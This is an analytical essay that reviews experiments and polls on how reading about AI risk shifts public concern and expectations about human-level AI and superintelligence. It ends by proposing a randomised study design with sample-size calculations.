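Bryson Gillette's 2025 question about whether expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI would have been a better one to repeat that autumn. A rise in the ratings would still have had two possible explanations. People might have learned about a rapid takeoff from the coverage. Or the same events, such as AI companies' reports that their systems were speeding up research, might have led journalists to write more about a takeoff and people who used those systems at work to expect one, without either group influencing the other.

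## Experiments in which people read about AI risk

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign the texts at random, so the groups should hold similar beliefs on average before reading. If their answers afterwards differ by more than chance would explain, the reading probably caused the difference, rather than the tendency of worried people to seek out worrying news.

Most experiments with texts about AI have measured how concerned people were afterwards. One also recorded when participants expected AI to automate jobs. None seems to have measured the gap people expect between human-level AI and superintelligence.

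### Concern, dates and the gap

A text could change any one of these without changing the others. Suppose someone expects human-level AI in 2040 and superintelligence in 2050, and rates their concern about AI at 4 out of 10. Here is how three texts might affect that person:

| | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Gap | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 2040 | 2050 | 10 years | 4 |
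| After a vivid account of human extinction | 2040 | 2050 | 10 years | 7 |
| After news that AI is advancing faster than expected | 2032 | 2042 | 10 years | 4 |
| After an argument for an intelligence explosion | 2040 | 2041 | 1 year | 4 |

A researcher who measured only concern would conclude that the last two texts had no effect. One who asked only when superintelligence would arrive would find that both texts made readers expect it eight or nine years sooner, but would miss that only one text changed the expected gap between human-level AI and superintelligence. Real texts probably change several beliefs at once, which makes it even more important to ask about each.

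### News articles about benefits and risks

The largest effects on concern come from a survey of 3,165 US adults in May 2024. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 read nothing more, while 829 people read a mock news article about AI's benefits and 877 read one about its risks. Both articles were just over 400 words and covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. Respondents then answered questions on seven-point scales. The figures below are differences from the control group.

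| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting AI to have good effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | no clear effect | +0.21 |
| Wanting scientists to understand all the problems before releasing more AI | no clear effect | +0.31 |

The article about risks had at least twice the effect of the one about benefits on the first two outcomes. The researchers also asked whether AI's benefits outweighed its risks. They report the same pair of figures for that question as for support for development, which may be a copying error.

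The comparison with the control group has a flaw. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than thirty seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so it probably contained more careless respondents. Comparing the readers of the two articles avoids this problem, and the differences are still large, at 1.2 points for AI's expected effects and 0.9 for support.

Shorter texts have moved opinion much less. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment from 2021, 59% of people who read one sentence about AI's promise supported developing it, compared with 55% of those who read one sentence about its dangers, including a possible end of humanity. Some participants also saw pictures of menacing AIs from films, which made no difference to their opinions. This result doesn't support the idea that briefly seeing a menacing AI is enough to change people's minds, though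 watching a whole film might have more effect than seeing a still picture.

The May 2024 articles were mostly about things that AI could do without reaching human level. One of the risks was that students might stop learning to write, which even a chatbot could cause. The questions were about "future advancements in AI" and gave no date or level of ability. The experiment shows that a few minutes of reading can change how people feel about AI, but it did not measure how quickly they expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI.

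### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that warnings of human extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Half of the May participants were British, and everyone else was American.

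Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential threats, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. A rise of 0.28 would result if 28% of readers moved up one point and the rest didn't change. In June the same people also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31. That is a smaller share of the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is important because Hoes and Gilardi had registered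 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four of 69 tests would look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

The headlines did not make people consistently less worried about immediate harms. In February, those who read about extinction also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms comes from May, when those who read them rated the impact of such harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed statistical significance after the correction, and there was no such drop in the larger June experiment. In June, all groups considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophes.

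Hoes and Gilardi came close to measuring expected dates when they asked how likely each outcome was "within the next ten years". But a low rating for catastrophe could come from someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2060, someone who expects both in 2060, or someone who expects superintelligence soon but thinks it will be harmless. Even a clear change in these ratings wouldn't have shown which belief had changed. Hoes and Gilardi realised that the February question had a similar problem. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, which mixes what AI could do with what it will do.

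### Which messages people find most compelling

A warning can change what people believe without making them want to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues looked for messages that would lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. They argue for mobilising the public to demand AI regulation, and the lead author works at the Seismic Foundation.

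The researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three short messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered fifteen questions, and in each question picked the most and the least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the eighteen. A typical respondent therefore saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages.

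Messages about jobs came first, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although according to the paper's abstract it did worst in every group.

This method only ranks the messages. Existential risk would come last if all eighteen messages alarmed people but those about extinction did so slightly less, or if none had any effect and people merely found the others better written. Trippenbach and colleagues did not ask what respondents believed before or after reading the messages, or count signatures on a real petition. Their ranking is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction make AI seem more dangerous.

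Three messages are also a small sample for judging a theme. In the mental health theme, one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality scored very badly. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people picked its messages as best about as often as worst. A different set of three messages about extinction might have done better or worse.

Trippenbach and colleagues think existential risk did badly because it seems diffuse and long-term, with no immediate personal stakes. How soon people expect superintelligence to follow human-level AI could matter, because extinction is not a long-term threat to someone who thinks human-level AI is close and superintelligence would follow within months. But the researchers didn't ask respondents when they expected human-level AI or superintelligence, so the low scores could equally come from people who think superintelligence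 is impossible or who dislike thinking about death.

### Why a reader's own report of change is weak evidence

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts about catastrophic risk. Reading took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, including 21% who were much more concerned, and about 80% had become more supportive of federal regulation.

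Wilson asked people how the reading had affected them, but did not measure their concern beforehand. Answering accurately required them to remember how worried they were three minutes earlier and separate that from how persuasive they found the text. Someone who agreed with the text might answer "more concerned" even if they had held the same view for years. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who may have wanted to help.

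The pilot had no control group that read something else or nothing, so its results can't show how much of the 79% came from the arguments and how much from answering a survey about AI. If 55% of people would report greater concern after reading any serious article about AI, for example, Wilson's texts would have added 24 percentage points, but nobody knows the real figure. Hoes and Gilardi had a control group, and their average effect was so small that about a quarter of readers moving up one point could account for it.

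Wilson randomly assigned people to the four texts, so the texts' effects can be compared. The differences were small enough to be chance (p = 0.18 for concern). Wilson nevertheless cites an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's *f*) as evidence that the reading had a moderate impact. Cohen's *f* is calculated from the differences between the four groups, so it doesn't measure how much reading any of the texts changed people. If all four had doubled everyone's concern, it would have been zero.

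Although the pilot is weak evidence about persuasion, its texts differ in an interesting way in how they treat time:

- A summary of expert opinion included AI researchers' forecasts of when AI would outperform people at every task, but no date for superintelligence.
- An explanation of how AI could pursue its goals too literally covered systems above human level but did not include a date for them.
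- An analogy compared humanity to an eight-year-old who must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. It introduced superintelligence as something companies want to create "eventually", and then merged the two levels in the phrase "superintelligent AGI".
- A story described people losing control of AI gradually. AI became able to do many computer-based tasks over a few years and highly capable in business and government strategy a few years after that, with repeated public debates along the way.

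The gradual story had the highest average scores for increased concern and increased support for regulation, but with about 25 readers per text, this could easily be due to chance. The result is still a reason to doubt that a warning needs a rapid takeoff to be frightening. A slow loss of control may be easier to believe, since each step resembles something companies already do.

### Telling people when AI will arrive

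The best evidence on whether a text can change when people expect AI developments comes from an experiment about jobs. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They randomly assigned each respondent either a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or no forecast.

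Reading any of the forecasts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology. An earlier forecast date generally did not add to this concern, and it did not increase support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

UC Merced's news article *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the survey took place in March 2024 and that participants also estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's. The forecast they had read barely affected these estimates. The article reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job, perhaps because it seemed more believable than a warning of upheaval within two years. This explanation is a guess, because the difference between the forecasts' effects may be due to chance.

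People can take a forecast seriously and still change their own estimate very little. Suppose someone expects automation in 2050 and gives the experts' date one tenth of the weight when revising that estimate. A forecast of 2026 would move their estimate to mid-2047, and a forecast of 2060 would move it to 2051. Forecasts 34 years apart would therefore produce estimates less than four years apart. With about 600 people in each group and a wide spread of answers, a survey could easily miss a difference that small.

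Automation also depends on more than what AI can do. A teacher might accept that a machine will be able to teach by 2030 but expect schools to keep human teachers for decades. That teacher would still expect to lose their job at the same time, even if their estimate of when human-level AI will arrive had changed a lot.

Timing did make a difference in a 2023 experiment by Choi, in which people saw greater risks in AI, but not greater benefits, when its effects were presented as near. Menon and Zhang's study is more relevant than Choi's to forecasts of human-level AI because its texts named particular years and described AI that could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses.

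Each text that participants read gave one date for one level of AI, and the experiment did not cover superintelligence. If people ignore a date for human-level AI, they may also ignore a claim that superintelligence will follow within a year. But they could be easier to persuade about the gap between the two. Most adults have some idea of how secure their job is, but many had heard little or nothing about an AI singularity when Morning Consult asked in 2023. People with no existing opinion to defend may accept the first figure they read.

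### Takeoff stories, books and films

No published experiment seems to have given *AI 2027* to members of the public and then asked when they expected human-level AI and superintelligence. The nearest equivalent used experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students and randomly gave each of them one of four readings. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that predicts a rapid intelligence explosion after AGI. The others were a summary of AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy about technology in general, and a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

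Before and after reading, participants rated nine statements, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", which 42% agreed with at the start. None of the readings, including Aschenbrenner's, had a statistically significant effect on their answers. Field suggests that experts hold firm and coherent worldviews, which a short text can't easily change. That may be right, but only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the study could easily have missed a shift of half a point on its five-point scale.

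The statement about AGI also combines a belief about when AGI will arrive with an attitude toward its danger. Someone might disagree with it because they think AGI is near, or because they think even a distant danger deserves attention. Evidence that AGI was closer would affect the first reason but not necessarily the second. Field also defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. That is well above human level, so even a perfect measure of when people expected AGI would leave out much of the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

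One participant, apparently responding to Aschenbrenner's argument, objected to predicting human-level intelligence by extending trends in computing power. The wider dispute over takeoff involves the same kind of disagreement. A reader who rejects the extrapolation has no reason to change their predicted dates, even if the story is vivid.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience at Harvard University thought before and after an event on 11 March 2026. At the event, Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of this danger. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated the event and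 raised counterarguments. The talk, discussion and questions lasted about an hour.

Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, but that exaggerates the change because respondents chose from broad ranges, and a few people crossing a boundary can shift the median by a whole range. Most respondents (54 of 89) chose the same range both times.

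The event had more effect on newcomers to the subject. Among fifteen people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded more to the counterarguments, although two people are too few to establish a pattern.

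Their survey improves on Wilson's by measuring beliefs before and after instead of asking people whether they had changed. But it had no control group, and people chose to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. The event that the study evaluated was also about one of the speaker's own publications. The overall rise is unlikely to be random fluctuation, since 29 people moved up and only six moved down, but it is unclear how much of it lasted even a week.

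The question about extinction had no time limit, and the survey didn't ask when superintelligence would arrive. An attendee could have raised their estimate after becoming convinced that superintelligence would be hard to control, while still expecting it in 2100. Another might have started to expect a takeoff within months. The survey would have recorded both as greater concern.

Films are even less well studied. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 104-minute documentary, came out in cinemas and on streaming services in 2026. MIRI's *The AI Doc* (2026) is a guide for viewers who want to know more, but nobody seems to have tested how the documentary affects beliefs about human-level AI or superintelligence.

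Trippenbach and colleagues offer one reason a story such as *AI 2027* might fail to persuade. People tend to underestimate exponential growth, so a takeoff feels unrealistic to them even when each step follows from the last. If AI's research ability doubled every four months, it would grow a hundredfold in just over two years. Someone who expected every four months to add only as much as the first four did would think it took 33 years.

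This could lengthen the gap people expect without making them any less worried about human-level AI. The bias is well established, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that such psychological barriers apply to AI. People may also doubt a rapid takeoff because bottlenecks or diminishing returns could slow AI research. Growth would then not stay exponential, and a reader who expects a longer gap than the story describes may be right.

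All respondents to Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll read an explicit claim that the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence would be short, so the poll cannot show whether the claim changed their minds.

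## Whether separating the two levels changes concern

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% of Americans opposed superhuman AI under current conditions and 57% opposed expert-level AI. Because every respondent had read about both levels, the survey shows how people judge the two once they can tell them apart, but not whether learning the distinction made them more or less worried.

### Three predictions

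Suppose someone hears that "advanced AI" could arrive around 2035 and could wipe out humanity, and rates their concern at 6 out of 10. They then learn that AI might match people in 2035 but not greatly surpass them until some time later.

People's concern might fall if they separate the two levels, because the most frightening kind of AI would seem further away. Menon and Zhang's experiment on job forecasts drew on construal level theory, which, as UC Merced explains, concerns how people's sense of time affects their judgements of risk. More broadly, the theory is about psychological distance. An event can seem distant because it is years away, because it would happen to other people, or because something unlikely would have to happen first. People tend to picture distant events more vaguely. Separating the levels could make superintelligence seem more distant because it would come later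 and depend on a further step that might fail.

Alternatively, their concern might rise because a vague worry has become a specific, named danger. People often find a risk more frightening when they can picture it. Travis M., in *What concerns people about AI?*, gives the example that people would probably say they were more scared of death if the question first reminded them that dying may be painful and that they would never see their loved ones again. The word "superintelligence" may also bring a picture to mind. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* speculates that the average person thinks of Skynet when asked about AI that is better than humans.

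A third possibility is that the person's total concern stays at 6 but moves from one level to the other. Psychologists use the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that a new fear displaces an old one because people can only worry so much. Someone who worried about AI taking their job might start to worry about superintelligence instead. Critics make a similar assumption when they complain that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms, although Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of such distraction.

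The evidence on distance is mixed. Menon and Zhang found that early dates generally alarmed people no more than distant ones. Their abstract on UC Merced's website points to a larger literature showing that making people feel closer to a risk doesn't necessarily make them support policies against it. If bringing a danger closer has so little effect, moving it further away may not calm people much either. But Choi's 2023 experiment found that people saw greater risks in AI when its effects seemed near. Neither study covered superintelligence.

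### Superintelligence in a list of sixteen worries

Travis M.'s study comes from Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research and free tools on reasoning. In October 2025 the researchers recruited 403 people in the United States to rate sixteen possible concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Participants saw the concerns one at a time in random order.

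In the study *What concerns people about AI*, superintelligence ranked thirteenth, with an average score above 2, or "somewhat concerned". A reader's comment on the forum version gives scores of 2.24 for low-quality AI content, in fourteenth place, and between 2.5 and 2.7 for the item in twelfth. Superintelligence must therefore have scored between 2.24 and 2.7. Misinformation came first with 3.2, followed by scams and authoritarian control.

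Superintelligence's exact rank means little, because the scores in the middle of the list were so close that a different sample could have reordered them. The gap between superintelligence and the top three is more reliable.

The definition of superintelligence may have lowered or raised its score. Participants read that it was a "hypothetical scenario" in which AI drastically surpasses human abilities in all domains and gains the power to shape civilisation, possibly harmfully. The word "hypothetical", which none of the other fifteen short definitions used, makes an event seem more distant and may have lowered the score. The references to power and harm went beyond describing ability and could have raised it.

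The list did not include human-level AI. The closest item was the elimination of jobs, which ranked fourth with a rating of 2.8. Participants were therefore more concerned about one likely consequence of human-level AI than about superintelligence, but they might have rated human-level AI itself quite differently.

The study also found that people who worried more about one of the sixteen concerns tended to worry more about the others. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48. This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide, which predicts that those who worry more about one concern will worry less about others. The evidence is not decisive, because some people may have more worry to divide than others, and some choose high numbers on any scale.

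Participants were also more worried about AI's effects on society than on their own lives. Fifty-five percent expressed high concern about society and 35% about themselves. Only 2.4% were more worried about themselves. This is the opposite of what we would expect if distance simply reduced concern, since other people's problems are more distant than one's own. But society contains far more people who could be harmed, and participants may have thought they were better prepared than most.

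In a small experiment on vividness, the study randomly assigned half of the participants to read only the one-sentence definitions. The others also read a longer description of each concern. The one for superintelligence included a billion coordinated copies of an AI smarter than anyone alive and the possible end of life on Earth. Average concern across the sixteen items was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

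The study is too small to support Travis M.'s conclusion that the extra detail made no difference. Three quarters of participants had average scores above 2, and the median was 2.63, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly 0.9. With 200 people in each group, the study could reliably have detected a rise of about a quarter of a point, but not a smaller one. Some of the longer texts also contained reassurance, such as a reminder that human biases may be harder to fix than AI's. The 0.14 figure is an average over all sixteen concerns, so it could hide a larger effect for superintelligence.

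Participants' self-rated knowledge of AI was unrelated to how worried they were. This is only weak evidence that distinguishing the two levels has little effect on concern. People who know more about AI are presumably better at telling the levels apart, but self-rated knowledge is a poor guide to what people know. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, which tested knowledge, high scorers were the most likely to expect serious harm from advanced AI built without safeguards.

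### Bans and pauses, by what they name

Another approach is to compare polls about restricting AI in general with polls about restricting superintelligence. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. PC Gamer reports that 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know.

Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 63% supported banning AGI that is smarter than humans, one of several bans covered in the AIMS supplement of the same year. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), an advocacy group's collection of results, covers slowing AI development in general. The most recent figures for superintelligence are from September 2026. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) gives the result for a combined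 pause and ban, and Mousicos gives the share of voters opposed to companies building superintelligent AI.

| What the question named | Position | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Prefer to slow development | Aug 2023 | 72% |
| AI in general | Support regulation that slows it | May–July 2023 | 71% |
| AI in general | Agree that it needs to slow down | Mar 2026 | 66% |
| AI more powerful than today's | Temporary ban rather than no regulation | June 2026 | 63% |
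| AI more powerful than today's | Temporary ban rather than safety standards | June 2026 | 21% |
| Expert-level AI | Never, or only once proven safe | Sept–Oct 2025 | 57% |
| AGI smarter than humans | Ban | May–July 2023 | 63% |
| Superintelligence | Regulation should prevent it | Sept 2023 | 63% |
| Superhuman AI | Never, or only once proven safe | Sept–Oct 2025 | 64% |
| Superintelligence | Ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | Feb 2026 | 69% |
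| AI smarter than humans | Not until companies can show control | June 2026 | 82% |
| Advanced AI and superintelligence | Pause the first, ban the second | Sept 2026 | 68% |
| Superintelligent AI | Oppose companies building it | Sept 2026 | 58% |

Results range from 58% to 82% for the questions that name only superintelligence or smarter-than-human AI. Every figure for AI in general falls within that range, so the table doesn't show that naming superintelligence makes people more or less willing to restrict AI.

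The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll gives the clearest reason for caution. The institute offered the same temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's in two pairs of options. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The level of AI, the date and the sample were the same, yet support differed by 42 points. The institute interprets the higher figure as opposition to having no rules rather than a call for prohibition.

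The three 63% figures in the table come from different questions. In 2023, 63% of respondents wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence, and 63% wanted to ban smarter-than-human AGI. In 2026, 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation at all. Because the questions differ, the matching figures don't show that opinion is stable.

The 63% result in 2023 and the 58% result in September 2026 came from different questions, so they do not show that opposition to superintelligence fell. The first question was about what regulation should aim for, and the second was about companies. A voter might oppose a company building superintelligence but accept a government project, or dislike the technology but distrust regulators more.

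Wording affects some survey answers more than others. When the AIMS researchers replaced the arguments for a six-month pause with arguments against it, support fell only from 69% to 66%. But 71% of respondents supported regulation that slows AI when asked about support, and 37% opposed it when asked about opposition. These add up to 108%, so some people's answers must have depended on which they were asked about. Noemi Dreksler and colleagues warn in GovAI's *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Second Raven gives an example from 2025, when Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split over whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs, while Pew found 50% concerned and only 10% excited.

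Comparing bans within one survey avoids differences in date and sample. In the AIMS supplement, 72% supported a ban on robot-human hybrids, 71% on AI-enhanced humans, about 70% on sentient AI and 63% on smarter-than-human AGI, the lowest of the four. Americans apparently objected somewhat less to smarter-than-human AI than to sentient AI or to combining humans with machines. But the survey had no question about banning AI that only equals people, so it can't show whether separating that level from superintelligence would change the results.

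News reports of such polls sometimes conflate the two levels. PC Gamer said that the 2023 question about superintelligence was "specifically" about AGI. Mind Matters' *New Poll Says Most People Don’t Want “Super AI”* (2023), apparently about the same poll, quotes a Vox passage in which AGI enthusiasts promise that superintelligence is coming. Readers of either article could have concluded that most Americans wanted to prevent human-level AI.

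### An experiment that would test the predictions

Nobody seems to have published a randomized experiment testing whether people's concern changes when they are told the difference between human-level AI and superintelligence, or when the stated gap between the two varies. A suitable design would have four groups. Two would read definitions of both levels, and two would read about a single term that covers both. Within each pair, one group would read that the gap is one year and the other that it is thirty.

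The second part is awkward because a blurred term has no gap. One solution is to describe a single technology that takes time to mature:

| | One year | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Both levels | AI matches people in 2035 and greatly surpasses them in 2036 | AI matches people in 2035 and greatly surpasses them in 2065 |
| One blurred term | "Very advanced AI" first appears in 2035 and is fully developed by 2036 | "Very advanced AI" first appears in 2035 and is fully developed by 2065 |

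All four texts should be the same length and mention the same benefits and dangers. Each could truthfully attribute its dates to some researchers, and participants should learn at the end that researchers disagree.

Superintelligence also arrives later in the thirty-year texts, so any drop in concern could come from the later date rather than the longer gap. The gap can't change while both dates stay fixed, but a fifth group told that human-level AI arrives in 2064 and superintelligence in 2065 could help separate the two explanations. If this group were as calm as the group that read 2035 and 2065, the date of superintelligence would probably explain the drop. If it were more worried, even though neither level arrives earlier, the short gap would be the likely cause.

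The researchers would measure overall concern first, then ask when participants expected each level, how worried they were about each, and which policies they supported. The order matters because asking about superintelligence would introduce the distinction to participants who were not supposed to see it. Participants would answer again a month later, after many of them had learned about both levels from the first questionnaire. The researchers could solve this by leaving the questions about separate levels out of the first questionnaire for a random half of each group.

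Concern should also include how much priority people give to AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and did name AI. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. "Don't care" is an exaggeration, since a person can care about more than two issues. Still, an experiment could raise people's estimate of the danger without making them do anything about it.

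### How many people it would need

Suppose that half of the people who read the blurred term are very concerned, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55% among those who read both definitions. They want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of finding a difference of that size if it exists. The number needed in each group compared is approximately

*n* = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570.

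Here 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when half of the people say yes. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.05 is the difference of five percentage points, and because it is squared, detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people.

To test whether the distinction matters on average, the researchers could combine the two groups that read both definitions and compare them with the two that read the blurred term. That would take about 3,140 people, or 785 for each of the four texts. If a third dropped out within the month, the study would need to start with about 4,700.

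It is much harder to test whether the distinction has a different effect when the gap is longer. The calming prediction depends on this, because the distinction should reassure people more if it places superintelligence thirty years away than if it places it one year away. The researchers would have to compare two differences, each with its own random error. Detecting a five-point difference between them takes about 3,140 people for each text, or around 12,500 in total.

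By the same formula, a study with 200 people in each group, like Clearer Thinking's, could reliably detect only a change from 50% to about 64%. A rating scale would help, especially if participants also rated their concern before reading. If the two ratings correlated at 0.64, the figure for Annenberg's question about AI's impact, the study would need about 40% fewer people. But the first rating might make some participants reluctant to change their answer.

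### What each result would mean

If presenting both definitions reduced concern only when the stated gap was thirty years, psychological distance would be the best explanation. Publicity about a rapid takeoff would then tend to cancel the calming effect. If concern fell even with a one-year gap, something else must be reassuring people, perhaps that human-level AI seems tame compared with superintelligence.

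If concern rose with both gaps, that would support the idea that people fear a named danger more than a vague one. If it rose only with the one-year gap, people would probably be frightened by the speed, and a campaigner who defined superintelligence without mentioning a rapid takeoff might not alarm anyone.

Unchanged overall concern would be harder to interpret, because worry about superintelligence could have risen while worry about human-level AI fell, which would match the third prediction. That shift could still affect politics, because voters might become more supportive of banning superintelligence and less interested in rules for systems that companies already sell.

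The average could also stay the same because people moved in opposite directions. Someone who thought AI could never do more than people can would learn of a new danger and might become more worried. Someone who had expected the first human-level machine to take over the world at once might become less worried. To find such groups, the researchers would have to ask people beforehand what they thought advanced AI could do.

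If concern did not change, the dates people gave for human-level AI and superintelligence would show why. A person who read "thirty years" and still expected a gap of two years had not accepted the text. If the expected gap lengthened but concern stayed the same, timing may matter less to people than other things. Travis M. suggests that values may drive concern about AI as much as facts do.

### Whether less concern would be a correction

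A drop in concern would be a correction if people had been overestimating the danger and a mistake otherwise. The experiment can't show whether they had been, because experts disagree about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Someone who treats the two levels as one assumes that superintelligence will exist as soon as human-level AI does. The median AI researcher in 2023 gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of human-level AI, and a 60% chance within thirty. A person who accepted those figures should lower their estimate for the first two years from near certainty to 10%, and would be right to worry less about that period. But losing all concern would be a mistake, because superintelligence would still be more likely than not within thirty years, which is within the lifetime of most adults.

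People who expect a takeoff within months would consider even the smaller drop in concern a mistake. If superintelligence will never arrive, as others think, people could reasonably stop worrying about it. Neither view would justify complacency about human-level AI, which could put people out of work or help criminals however long the gap before superintelligence.

The length of the gap also affects urgency more than how bad the outcome would be. A person who learns that a dam will probably fail in thirty years instead of next year has good reason to worry less now, but not to cancel the repairs. A single concern score would mix urgency and severity, so the researchers could ask separately how serious the danger is and how soon governments should act.

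Researchers could also give another group both definitions and the full range of expert opinion, from months to decades to never. That group's answers would be a better standard than those of people who had read only one estimate. If people who first read a term that blurs the two levels became less worried after seeing the full range, that would be some reason to call the change a correction. If people who had read only "thirty years" became more worried after seeing it, the single estimate had probably reassured them too much.
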